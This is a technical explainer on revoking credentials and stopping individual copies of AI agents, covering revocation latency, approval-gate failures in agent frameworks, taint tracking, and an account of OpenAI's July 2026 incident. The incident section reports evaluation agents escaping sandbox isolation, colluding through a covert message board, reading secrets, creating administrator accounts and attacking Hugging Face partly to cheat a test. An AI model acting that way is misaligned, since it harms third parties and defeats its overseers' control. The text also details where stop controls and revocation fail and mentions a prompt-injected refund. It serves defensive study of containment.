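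Copy 614 can give its helper a more limited token in two main ways. It can ask the login server to exchange its own token for a narrower one. This adds a delay, but the server can keep track of the helper and later refuse to serve it. Copy 614 can also create the limited token itself, offline, using a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits. This is quicker, but the issuer may never have a record of the helper. South calls revocation in these architectures "largely unsolved", because there is no clear way to pass a withdrawal down a chain of offline tokens.

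Ganesan would require the helper to have its own attested key. Its mandate could cover only services and actions in the parent's mandate, and could not outlast it. Under *InterSAGE*, revoking a parent also invalidates all its descendants. That is sensible if copy 614 gave its helpers bad instructions, but it also stops a helper that is halfway through useful work. Zhu and Wang let a descendant continue after such a revocation only if an independent authority gives it a new grant, though for a price comparison it would be simpler to start again.

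In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) tested what happens when a shutdown stops a coordinating agent but not its workers. The five workers had one-hour OAuth tokens. After the coordinator was killed, they made another 175 tool calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens still had almost an hour left.

### Five ways to withdraw a key

The main methods of withdrawing a key differ in how much work the service that checks the key must do, and in what happens when that service loses contact with the issuer.

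| Method | What the service does | If it can't reach the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for expiry | Reads the expiry time | The credential works until that time |
| Revocation list | Downloads a list of withdrawn keys and looks up each one | It relies on an old list or starts refusing everybody |
| Online check | Asks the issuer about each request | It either accepts requests unchecked or refuses healthy copies too |
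| Pushed event | Listens for notices and updates its own rules | It misses the notice and keeps accepting the key |
| Refusal to renew | Reads the expiry time | The withdrawn credential still expires on time |

Waiting for expiry is enough to withdraw a credential that nobody will renew. Huang and colleagues give the example of a credential that lasts 15 minutes and covers a single job with a single tool. If software renews a credential automatically, waiting achieves nothing unless somebody also tells the issuer to stop renewing it.

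**Refusal to renew** combines expiry with that instruction. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes. The agent then has to request a new one, and the issuer refuses if somebody has withdrawn the agent's access. The services need no new software. If the issuer goes offline, however, copies that should keep their access can't renew either.

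Deochake's heartbeat scheme shortens the wait further. A parent agent produces a signed message every ten seconds, and its children must include a recent one whenever they authenticate. A service refuses messages more than 30 seconds old. It can check them offline because it needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. If the parent stops, all its children lose access within about 40 seconds. Deochake repeated the five-worker test with a 20-second heartbeat limit, and the workers made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none.

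The scheme depends on accurate clocks. When the service's clock ran 30 seconds slow, children kept access for 70 seconds. The scheme also fails if an attacker steals the parent's signing key and keeps producing heartbeats.

The scheme is less convincing as a way to stop one copy. Deochake would have the parent stop sending heartbeats to that child, but the same signed message works for all of the parent's children. A sibling could pass it on, since the scheme supports forwarding between peers as one of its delivery methods. To stop copy 614 alone, the company would probably still need the services to refuse that copy's key.

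**Revocation lists** take little computation to check but can be out of date. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a scheme in which services sign receipts for agents' actions, lets its users keep a stored copy of the key registry for up to 24 hours. A purchasing system that updated its list of withdrawn keys only that often could accept copy 614's orders for most of a day after its key was withdrawn. Under the scheme, receipts remain valid if a public log recorded them before the withdrawal. The scheme uses the log's timestamp because a compromised signer could backdate its own. A similar rule would let the company withdraw copy 614's key without casting doubt on its earlier, correct orders.

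The most direct method is an **online check**, in which the service confirms with the issuer that copy 614's key is still good before accepting the order. This adds a network trip to every request, which the capability-token proposal describes as acceptable in most cases. When a service must check every link in a chain of delegation, the delay grows with the length of the chain.

Web certificates have long used both lists and online checks (through a protocol called OCSP). Deochake puts the delay before a withdrawal takes effect at hours to days for both, compared with 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth tokens. Online checks can be slow because browsers and servers store an answer and reuse it until it expires. Browsers that couldn't reach the issuer have also usually accepted the certificate, since otherwise a fault at one issuer would make many websites unreachable. An attacker who can block the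 check can therefore keep using a withdrawn certificate. For agents that spend money, refusing the request when the check can't be completed is the better default, but the company should expect this to cause an occasional outage.

With **pushed events**, the issuer notifies services when it withdraws a key, which avoids both the repeated queries and the long wait. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standardizes these notices. However, successful delivery of a notice doesn't mean that the services have acted on it.

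In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested revocation on 16 cloud machines. The system had eight gateways, which allow or block an agent's requests to its tools, and two receivers, which each pass revocation notices to four of the gateways. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the issuer recorded a successful delivery. Its four gateways never received the notice and let through 112 of the 225 test calls, all of which took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and again when they rebuilt the system and repeated the experiment.

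The proportion depends on how the team divided the calls between the receivers, so it doesn't indicate how often such faults happen. The experiment shows that an engineer should wait for confirmation from each gateway before declaring copy 614 cut off. A backup that asks the issuer for missed notices may not help, because the issuer has already marked that notice as delivered.

Repairing gaps in the delivery of withdrawal notices also adds traffic. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways with 20% of the delivery paths blocked. Gateways let through 0.9 unauthorised calls each when notices were pushed to them with an independent repair route, compared with 50.5 when they read a log at intervals. The repair route used about eight messages per gateway and the log about six. With half the paths blocked, repair needed 9.5 messages per gateway, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set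 in advance.

A cap on the number of uses can back up any of these methods. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent making 100 calls per time step. With a credential that lasted 60 steps, the agent made 6,000 unauthorised calls after the credential was withdrawn. Checking on use reduced this to 2,400, pushing the withdrawal over a network with a five-step delay reduced it to 500, and limiting the credential to 50 calls reduced it to 50. These figures follow almost directly from the settings, since the number of unauthorised calls is roughly the call rate multiplied by the delay. They show that a delay nobody would notice with a human user can matter a great deal with a fast agent.

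The cap is much less effective for a slow agent. A copy that places 30 orders an hour would take 100 minutes to use up 50 calls, so its credential also needs an expiry time. The cap applies separately to each permission, so an agent with several permissions can make correspondingly more calls.

### How long it takes to stop one copy

Withdrawing a key is the last part of stopping a copy. The whole delay is

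time to stop = detection + identification + decision + propagation.

Detection lasts from the first bad action until somebody or something notices it. Identification means finding the copy responsible. Decision covers choosing what to stop and getting approval. Propagation lasts until every service refuses the key.

Suppose copy 614 orders a pallet every two minutes. A clerk notices after 20 minutes, an engineer needs ten minutes to trace the orders to copy 614, and a manager takes five minutes to approve withdrawing its key.

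When services check credentials offline, a copy of an agent keeps access until its current credential expires, even if the issuer refuses to renew it. Suppose the copy uses one-hour credentials and renews them halfway through. If the issuer starts refusing at a random moment, the current credential is between 0 and 30 minutes old, so the copy keeps access for another 30 to 60 minutes, or 45 minutes on average. With five-minute credentials, it keeps access for 2.5 to 5 minutes, or 3.75 on average.

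| Illustrative case | Before withdrawal (minutes) | Average propagation (minutes) | Time to stop (minutes) | Pallets ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour credentials, checked offline | 35 | 45 | 80 | About 40 |
| Five-minute credentials, checked offline | 35 | 3.75 | 39 | About 19 |
| Online check for every order | 35 | Close to 0 | 35 | About 17 |

Moving from one-hour to five-minute credentials saves about 41 minutes. Adding online checks saves less than four minutes more. After that, the company would do better to work on detection, for example by having the order service flag the first order for more than ten boxes.

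Individual keys also make it faster to identify a copy. If all the copies shared a key, the engineer might have to search by elimination. Ten rounds of six minutes each would take an hour, compared with ten minutes in the example.

Adding copy 614 to the order service's list of blocked names makes its next order fail, so the withdrawal takes effect sooner without any change to the credentials. Credential lifetimes matter more for services that the company doesn't control or that are too numerous to update by hand.

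In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) measured how quickly a system can respond to an intruder when software handles every step. The experiments used decoys, including a fake key that no legitimate program should need. In a cloud test, a login to a decoy system triggered an alarm, and the gateway refused the intruder's next request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. In a separate test with several agents, three attackers lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the system served them the fake key. The system revoked each attacker's access as soon as it first used the key, so most of that time passed before there was anything to detect. The other agents kept their access because each had its own signed identity.

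The same experiments showed a danger in revoking keys without a human decision. One legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the fake one, used that instead and lost access. The error did little harm because the revocation lasted only 15 minutes. These were single runs with small models against one mock service, so they don't show how often this would happen.

That is a good argument for making the first response reversible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between suspending an agent's credential and retiring it. It lists many reasons for revocation, including a leaked credential, unusual calls, tampering with an agent's memory and a change of model or instructions. Some of these, such as unusual calls, are only grounds for suspicion. The company could let software suspend copy 614 at the first pallet and have a person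 decide whether to retire it.

### What thousands of keys cost

Shorter-lived credentials mean more work for the issuer. If 10,000 copies renew one-hour credentials every 30 minutes, the issuer has to produce about 5.6 a second, or 480,000 a day. With five-minute credentials renewed every 2.5 minutes, that rises to about 67 a second, or 5.76 million a day. If each one generates a one-kilobyte log record, the log grows by nearly 6 GB a day instead of about half a gigabyte. A company running 10,000 AI agents can probably afford the storage, but searching the log during an incident will take longer.

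The cryptography is fast. On an Apple M2 workstation, Deochake's software generated a key in 0.05 milliseconds and fully verified a child's proof in 0.16 milliseconds. Generating 67 keys would take about three milliseconds. Storing records reliably is slower. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a simple database took 3.8 seconds to store 1,024 confirmations from gateways, writing each one safely to disk before starting the next. At that speed, recording 67 new credentials a second would keep the database busy about a quarter of the time. Checking facts about each copy before issuing its credential would add to the load.

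The load at peak times will be higher than these averages. If the company starts all 10,000 copies at nine in the morning, they will all request credentials at once and then renew at the same times all day. Adding a small random delay to each renewal spreads the load. Many copies will also request credentials at once after an outage, so the issuer needs a good deal of spare capacity.

Under Ganesan's design, 10,000 copies that each use five services would need 50,000 keys. A person has to sign a mandate before a credential becomes usable, and nobody will sign 50,000 mandates individually. The company would have to approve a few parent agents and let them pass narrower mandates to the rest, so withdrawing one parent's access could stop a large group.

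The most serious drawback is dependence on the issuer. With one-hour credentials, the first copies lose access 30 minutes after the issuer fails, and all of them lose it within an hour. With five-minute credentials, the first copies lose access after 2.5 minutes, and all 10,000 are locked out after five. A withdrawn copy keeps its access for the same intervals, so cutting off faulty copies sooner also leaves the company less time to repair the issuer. A reasonable compromise is to use credentials lasting an hour or so for routine work and have the order service check credentials online before it spends money.

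An attacker who takes over the issuer can create valid credentials in the name of any copy. Withdrawing copy 614's key is then useless, because the attacker can issue another or pose as copy 615. The company has to replace the issuer's own signing key and give every copy a new credential, which interrupts all of them. Using ten issuers, each serving 1,000 copies, would confine the damage to one group if services accept each issuer's signature only for its own copies. The company would then have ten signing keys to protect.

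## Why a copy that has been stopped can still act

Suppose an engineer cancels copy 614's task, ends its process and withdraws its key, all by 10:00. At 10:04 the supplier confirms an order for another pallet. Copy 614 had put that order in a queue at 9:58, and the program that reads the queue has its own key, so withdrawing copy 614's key did not block the order. The purchase is a late effect, an action that takes place after somebody has supposedly stopped the instance that caused it.

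Copy 614 didn't resist the shutdown. By 10:00 the order no longer depended on the copy, so a more obedient model would have made no difference.

### Four places to apply a stop

| Stop | What it ends | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | The copy's work on that task, if the software cooperates | An order already under way, helpers, queued orders |
| End the process | One program on one machine | Helpers elsewhere, queued and scheduled orders, a replacement process |
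| Withdraw the credential | New requests that use it | The copy itself, tokens derived from the credential, orders that a service has already accepted |
| Cut access to the model | New decisions by the copy | Tool calls under way, scripts, queued and scheduled orders |

Cancelling a task usually means asking software to stop it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that two common protocols, the Model Context Protocol and A2A (which agents use to assign tasks to one another), define cancellation this way. A remote service that acknowledges the request has only agreed to try. It may be too late to stop a job that is nearly finished, and the service may not know about jobs that the task started elsewhere.

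Ending the process is more forceful, but it stops only that process. A helper on another machine keeps comparing prices, and a scheduled order still goes out at noon. Kubernetes may also start a replacement pod within seconds, and that pod may load copy 614's saved memory.

Withdrawing the key has the delays described in the previous section, and some work can continue even after every service refuses the key. A service may check the key when it prepares an operation but not when it completes the operation. If the supplier reserved the pallets at 9:58 under a valid key, it may ship them at 10:04 without checking the key again.

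Without its model, a copy can't decide what to do next. CrowdStrike, a security company, released AI Kill Switch on November 3, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the product blocks an agent's access to its models at a gateway, either CrowdStrike's own or another company's. The models keep running for everyone else.

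CrowdStrike (2026) describes the product as a foundation for "coordinated agent containment". Most of that containment is still in development, including controls for devices, cloud systems, identities, online applications and browsers. The company also plans to let customers end an agent's processes on their devices, but has given no date, according to EconoTimes.

Blocking copy 614 at the gateway would stop it from misreading more price lists. The block wouldn't remove the order from the queue or stop a script that the copy had written to reorder every hour. A copy that could reach a second model by another route could also carry on. Blocking only copy 614 would require a separate key for it at the gateway.

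### Actions that go through during an approval pause

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that handles the steps between the model and its tools. Frameworks have their own controls for stopping a run. A developer can require a person's approval before a sensitive action, cancel the run, or set a time limit.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls do what an operator would expect. Khan expressed that expectation as four guarantees, which apply to the actions an operator wants to control:

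- While a run waits for approval, none of these actions takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a run resumes after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
- Once the caller sees that the run has stopped because of a cancellation or timeout, no further action takes effect.

The frameworks don't formally promise any of this. Khan infers it from the names of the controls, the documentation and common advice to developers.

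Khan tested six open-source frameworks without an AI model, so any failure came from the framework. The tests used very small workflows that Khan wrote out of ordinary functions, in which an "action" was a line that a function added to a log. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, so each test had a yes-or-no result.

| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Repeated action after resuming | Late action after cancellation | Late action after a timeout |
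|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no gate before actions | Not tested | Yes | The action finishes before the timeout error appears |

Five of the six frameworks can pause an action for approval before it runs, and in all five, another action running in parallel went through during the pause. Suppose copy 614 requests a pallet order and a truck to collect it in the same turn. The order needs a manager's approval, so the framework pauses it but still books the truck. By the time the manager rejects the order, the truck is on its way. A faster manager wouldn't help, because the framework finishes booking the truck before anyone can reject the order.

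Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval gate took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the gate did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step. The gate therefore holds back actions that depend on it, but an operator may wrongly assume that it also holds back actions in the same step.

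Whether a cancellation works depends on details that an engineer is unlikely to know during an incident. In most of the Python frameworks, a tool written to pause and resume cooperatively stopped cleanly. The same tool running on a separate thread finished its work after the caller had seen the cancellation. In JavaScript, even the cooperative version finished its work despite being cancelled.

Some frameworks avoid some of these failures. Three keep a record of completed work, so they don't repeat it after a pause. OpenAI's framework rejects a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt. Khan also tested Temporal, which records each completed step so that long jobs can survive a crash. Temporal didn't repeat actions, but it had the other problems, and its documentation doesn't suggest that it avoids them.

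### How often models trigger the problem

A parallel action can take effect only if the model issues several requests at once. Khan gave four models three tasks each and ran every task 100 times in LangGraph.

| Model | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |
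| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Whenever a model requested the sensitive action together with another call, the action took effect during the pause.

The total of about 18% is not an estimate for real deployments, because Khan chose the three tasks for their tendency to produce parallel requests. The test workflow also put the approval request and the sensitive action on separate branches. A developer who put the action after the approval would probably have avoided the problem, as the random workflows suggest.

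On ordinary tasks, the models mostly made changes one at a time. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines. In 431 turns with tool calls, 71 sets of requests included a sensitive action, and none of those sets also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o asked for two or more changes at once in nine of its 52 sets, while Claude never did.

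This is only a habit, and the task can change it. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each had two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both actions together in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause a model to request actions together. After reading a support ticket with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs. These are older models, and newer ones may make more or fewer parallel requests.

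Evidence of harm outside the laboratory is more limited. Khan found 13 public reports of failed stop controls in three projects. Several describe work that was repeated or not cancelled, but none describes an action that went through while someone was deciding whether to approve another.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve each action just before it happens. A short piece of code around each tool submits the action to the gate with a run ID and a key that identifies the action (a label, not a cryptographic key). The tool runs only if the gate releases the action. Otherwise the gate refuses it or holds it for a person to decide.

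The gate refuses any action that a person has rejected or that it has already released. When an engineer cancels a run, the gate refuses all later requests under that run's ID, including those from a thread that is still running. Work in other runs continues, so the purchasing company would need to give each copy its own run ID to stop one without stopping the others.

With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. Khan also tested whether the gate blocked legitimate changes. In 20 τ-bench conversations, it released all 20 and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. Saving every decision to disk before replying raises the delay to around 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is negligible for an order that takes a supplier a second to process. The code around the tools is 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript, though in a large company, finding every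 tool that needs it could take much longer than adding it.

All of this depends on every action passing through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool's actions go ahead unchecked. Khan therefore recommends having the operating system block all network traffic from the tools except traffic to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it runs, and somebody will probably notice. Tools that act through shared files or memory need separate restrictions.

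The gate can't recall an action it has released. Tools have to treat an unavailable gate as a refusal, so an outage stops all the actions it controls. For the purchasing company, the order service is the obvious place for the gate, since no other program can buy from the supplier. A gate there would control orders but not, for example, an email in which copy 614 promises to buy 40 pallets.

### A worker that serves two principals

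If each job belongs to one run, it makes sense to block the cancelled run. Zhu and Wang deal with a harder case, in which one worker acts on behalf of two people or organisations, called its principals.

In one example, a remote worker serves two principals, A and B. Work for A places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. Somebody then shuts down A's work. The service confirms the cancellation, the login server revokes the token, and A's local process exits. The shutdown appears to have worked, but the message is still in the queue, and the worker can use it to turn the reservation into a purchase.

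Shutting down the worker would prevent the purchase, but it would also stop B's jobs, which are valid and depend on the same worker. Keeping the worker running and relabeling A's job as B's would be the opposite mistake, because A's withdrawn permission would stay in effect under another name. In the purchasing company, A and B could be two managers whose requests go to copies 614 and 615, and the worker could be a shared program that confirms reservations for both.

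Zhu and Wang's protocol begins by **retiring the authority**. A central ledger marks the current version of A's permission as expired, and from then on nobody can get new tokens or delegate work under it. Jobs that already have permission can still go through at this point.

The next step is to **fence each service** that can carry out an action, so that it refuses any request that relies on A's retired permission, even if the request comes from the shared worker. Services are fenced at slightly different times, so one may accept one of A's jobs shortly before its fence is in place. That action stands, but the service has to issue a receipt for it.

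The protocol also has to **account for messages in transit**. Suppose one service reports that it has nothing left to send, then sends a message, and the receiving service reports an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Both reports were true when made, but a job is still active. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique ID. For every message sent under the old permission, the records must show that a known recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired. If a recipient accepted it, the records must also account for the resulting job.

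Principal B's jobs continue as before. A job that used principal A's permission may continue only if B's permission is enough on its own, and only after a new authorization for exactly the same work. A job that needed both principals' approval ends when A's permission ends.

The protocol then gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means A's retired permission can't cause any new action at the services on the list. "Not quiescent" means the check found something still active, such as an open job or an undelivered message. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because a service didn't respond. Waiting longer never turns an indeterminate result into a quiescent one, so an hour without pallets would not count as proof.

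Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 scenarios. In the main comparison, the worker had already scheduled an action before anyone intervened.

| Intervention | Runs | What happened to the scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | It went through after the worker acknowledged the cancellation |
| Retired permission, no fence | 1 | It went through |
| Retired permission and a fence | 2 | The fence rejected it |

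The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded its data before the shutdown. All 17 scenarios ended as expected. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

These tests support the protocol's logic and show that the fence is what stops a late action. They don't show how well the protocol works with real services, because the prototype ran locally and its "actions" were entries in a file. The safety proofs also assume that somebody has listed every service, queue and route in advance, and that each action has to pass a fence.

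An ordinary supplier's website probably won't offer a fence or a list of everything pending under one customer's permission. The purchasing company could then reach a quiescent verdict for its own order service, but its verdict for the supplier would remain indeterminate, and somebody would still have to phone the supplier. Even a quiescent verdict doesn't cover cancelling the pallets that copy 614 has already bought.

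### Checking that the stop has worked

A company that only wants to confirm the withdrawal of one key can use a simpler test. Liu and colleagues, whose cloud experiment showed that a receiver can store a withdrawal notice without passing it on, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the withdrawal.
2. The issuer's system queues a notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
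4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the key.
6. No action that the key controls takes place during a set period.

They count the withdrawal as complete only when there is evidence for the last two stages as well as the first. Evidence for the sixth stage must come from where actions happen, such as the database or the supplier's order book. A gateway's report that it refused a request isn't enough.

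In another version of this test, a live agent worked on ten file and database tasks, and its access was withdrawn after its first tool call. When the notice reached every gateway, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the notice reached only the fourth stage for some gateways, the agent made 344 later calls, which caused 145 changes to files or databases. The agent was free to retry or change its plan, and it presumably made more calls in the second case because they kept succeeding.

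### Other agents that have read the faulty output

Blocking copy 614's permission doesn't stop another copy from using its own permission to act on copy 614's mistake. Suppose copy 614 saves its misread version of the price list in a shared folder. Copy 615 reads the file and orders pallets under its own name, with its own valid key. Agents can influence one another through almost any shared storage, as OpenAI's agents did through a message board in July 2026.

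*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem in a smart home. A planning agent gave an assistant a device schedule with one corrupted entry. The assistant answered users' questions and switched a desk lamp on and off. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. Fifteen seconds after the assistant started serving users, an alert flagged the schedule as faulty. The table gives averages over five runs.

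| Response to the alert | Faulty lamp commands that still went through | Healthy automation commands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future connections | 11 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team, including the assistant | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock | 0 | 10 |

Blocking access to the schedule achieved nothing, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking every device command protected the lamp but also stopped the automation agent, which had done nothing wrong.

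Airlock records what each agent reads and writes, and a gateway checks each command to a device. After an alert, Airlock traces the faulty output forward to every agent that has used it, directly or through another agent. The gateway then refuses device commands from those agents. In the researchers' tests, agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions by the time of the alert, so clearing queued commands instead would have missed the other 75.

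Airlock's advantage in this test is smaller than it may appear from the table. Its default setting pauses every affected agent, which here had the same result as stopping the team. A more selective setting withdrew only the assistant's permission to use the lamp and let the assistant keep answering users, but its answers still used the faulty schedule. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule worked best, with all 45 of the assistant's answers correct, compared with nine under Airlock.

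Airlock also needs access to everything that agents pass to one another. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, Airlock treats all of them as used, which is safe but can stop healthy work. Zhan and colleagues didn't design it for agents that try to evade it.

To find everything that copy 614 has set in motion, a company needs both Airlock, which tracks information, and a record of lineage, which tracks delegated work. The legal paper *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), like *InterSAGE*, would extend a withdrawal to an agent's sub-agents. The withdrawal would then cover a helper with a token from copy 614, but not copy 615, which only read a file.

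An individual name lets the engineer find copy 614 and block it. If the company has no lineage records, the order service will still accept pallet orders from a helper called copy 1007, because nothing connects the helper to copy 614. If the company has lineage records but no check at the order service, the engineer may know about the order waiting in the queue but be unable to stop it.

The order service can refuse the order at 10:04 only if it can trace the order to copy 614. The program that reads the queue therefore has to pass on copy 614's run number with the order, in a form the program can't alter. If the program submits the order under its own name alone, the order service will receive a valid request from a program that nobody has blocked.

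## How responders contained OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. But they could all reach one internal service that supplied software packages, and agents misused it to leave messages for one another and to get onto the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to find a way to cheat on the test.

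Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) describes the company's systems and its response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), describes what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. By their count, roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the message board, and about 700 of those 1,200 attacked Hugging Face.

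OpenAI's responders had to work out which agents were causing the trouble and how much to stop. Between June 27 and July 29, they went from stopping nothing to stopping a whole family of models.

### What the package service's logs could show

Until early July, many research workloads logged in to the package service with the same credential. OpenAI says this was by design. As with the purchasing company's single password, someone reading a log of accounts could tell that some research workload had written a file, but not which one.

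OpenAI doesn't describe the logs in detail, so this is partly inference. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to one evaluation, called ExploitGym, so the logs or some other record must have included more than the account name. Responders could therefore identify the group of agents involved, though perhaps not the individual copy.

From June 26, agents also had administrator access to the service and created their own accounts. These accounts would stand out in a list of users, but an account's name would be poor evidence of which agent was using it, since agents were sharing credentials on the message board.

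On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads and rebuilt the service. But on July 8, an agent recreated the message board using "unauthenticated" requests, which don't require a credential, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report.

Removing the shared credential was sensible, because agents had used it to gain administrator access, but it probably made it slightly harder to attribute actions to particular agents. The old log entries would have included an account name shared by many workloads, and the new ones would have had none. Network addresses might still have distinguished one sandbox from another, but neither source says whether they did. Responders had also lost a way to cut agents off, because revoking a credential doesn't stop an agent that isn't using it. Giving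 each run its own credential would have solved both problems only if the service had refused every request without one.

### How the stop widened

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What could still run |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Nothing | The whole evaluation |
| July 5 | The package service and the agents' credentials | The models, which returned to cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | Active ExploitGym runs, then all new ones | Other work with the same models |
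| By July 23 | All reported workloads of the research model's family | At least one version that nobody had found |
| July 25 | Training and inference for the research model and models derived from it | The same undiscovered version |
| July 29 | That version | GPT-5.6 Sol, a separate model that customers were using |

On June 27, responders knew that agents in the evaluation were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. In late May, a different internal team had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

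Responders took the service offline on July 5, after the agents had overloaded it and caused an outage. They kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had regained internet access and built a new board.

The next alert came on July 19 at 12:03 UTC, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and the like), took control of a machine and created an administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 on July 20, more than seven hours after they began stopping runs. In total, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, ended six pods that agents had started and disabled 311 repositories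 used for messages, all of which would have remained if responders had only stopped the agents.

Agents could also use what other agents had left behind. On July 19, agents running a different research model found key material from the earlier activity in the package service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. This is the same problem as copy 615 acting on copy 614's file, except that here the file could be used to make a key.

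By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads of the research model's family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. The technical report doesn't explain what training or inference was left to stop on July 25. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to say that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. The next day, staff found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) from the same family. It had been receiving little traffic, which may be why they had missed it.

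Six days passed between the report that everything had stopped and the discovery that something was still running. To confirm a stop at this level, a company needs a complete list of everywhere each version of a model is running. Naming every agent wouldn't produce that list unless somebody also recorded which weights each agent used.

The stop did not extend to the GPT-5.6 Sol model itself, which powered about 5% of the agents involved, and OpenAI reports no effect on the availability of its products. In a later test, Sol's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. If that result holds in ordinary use, it was reasonable to stop the agent type, Sol in the test configuration, and leave the model available to customers.

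### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face was the target of the agents' activity. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse but didn't know which model was behind them.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of a later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters between July 9 and 13. Hugging Face recovered many of the agents' logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over, then matched the entries to its own records. The summary refers throughout to "the agent" in the singular, and nothing in it suggests that Hugging Face could count the copies, let alone tell apart the roughly 700 that Wijk and colleagues later found.

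Hugging Face could contain the agents without individual identities because it had no reason to keep any of them working. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the credentials, which shut out every copy at once. Wijk and colleagues found signs of the shutout in the agents' reasoning. One agent told the others that its Hugging Face token had stopped working. Another decided that the service was probably overloaded and that it should wait.

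OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through credentials. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had, which Willison (2026) highlights as the moment of discovery in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service. These clues identified the organisation running the agents, but not any individual agent.

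### Linking names on the board to individual runs

Agents chose their own names on the message board, often based on their tasks. The one that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. Another agent with the same task later took a name that also began with PHASEONE and became one of the main organisers. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned that it was part of a name only on their third visit to OpenAI.

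The investigators needed the transcripts to find out whether each name belonged to one agent. A transcript records the reasoning and actions of a single run, meaning one agent's attempt at one task. The investigators took a message from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that produced it.

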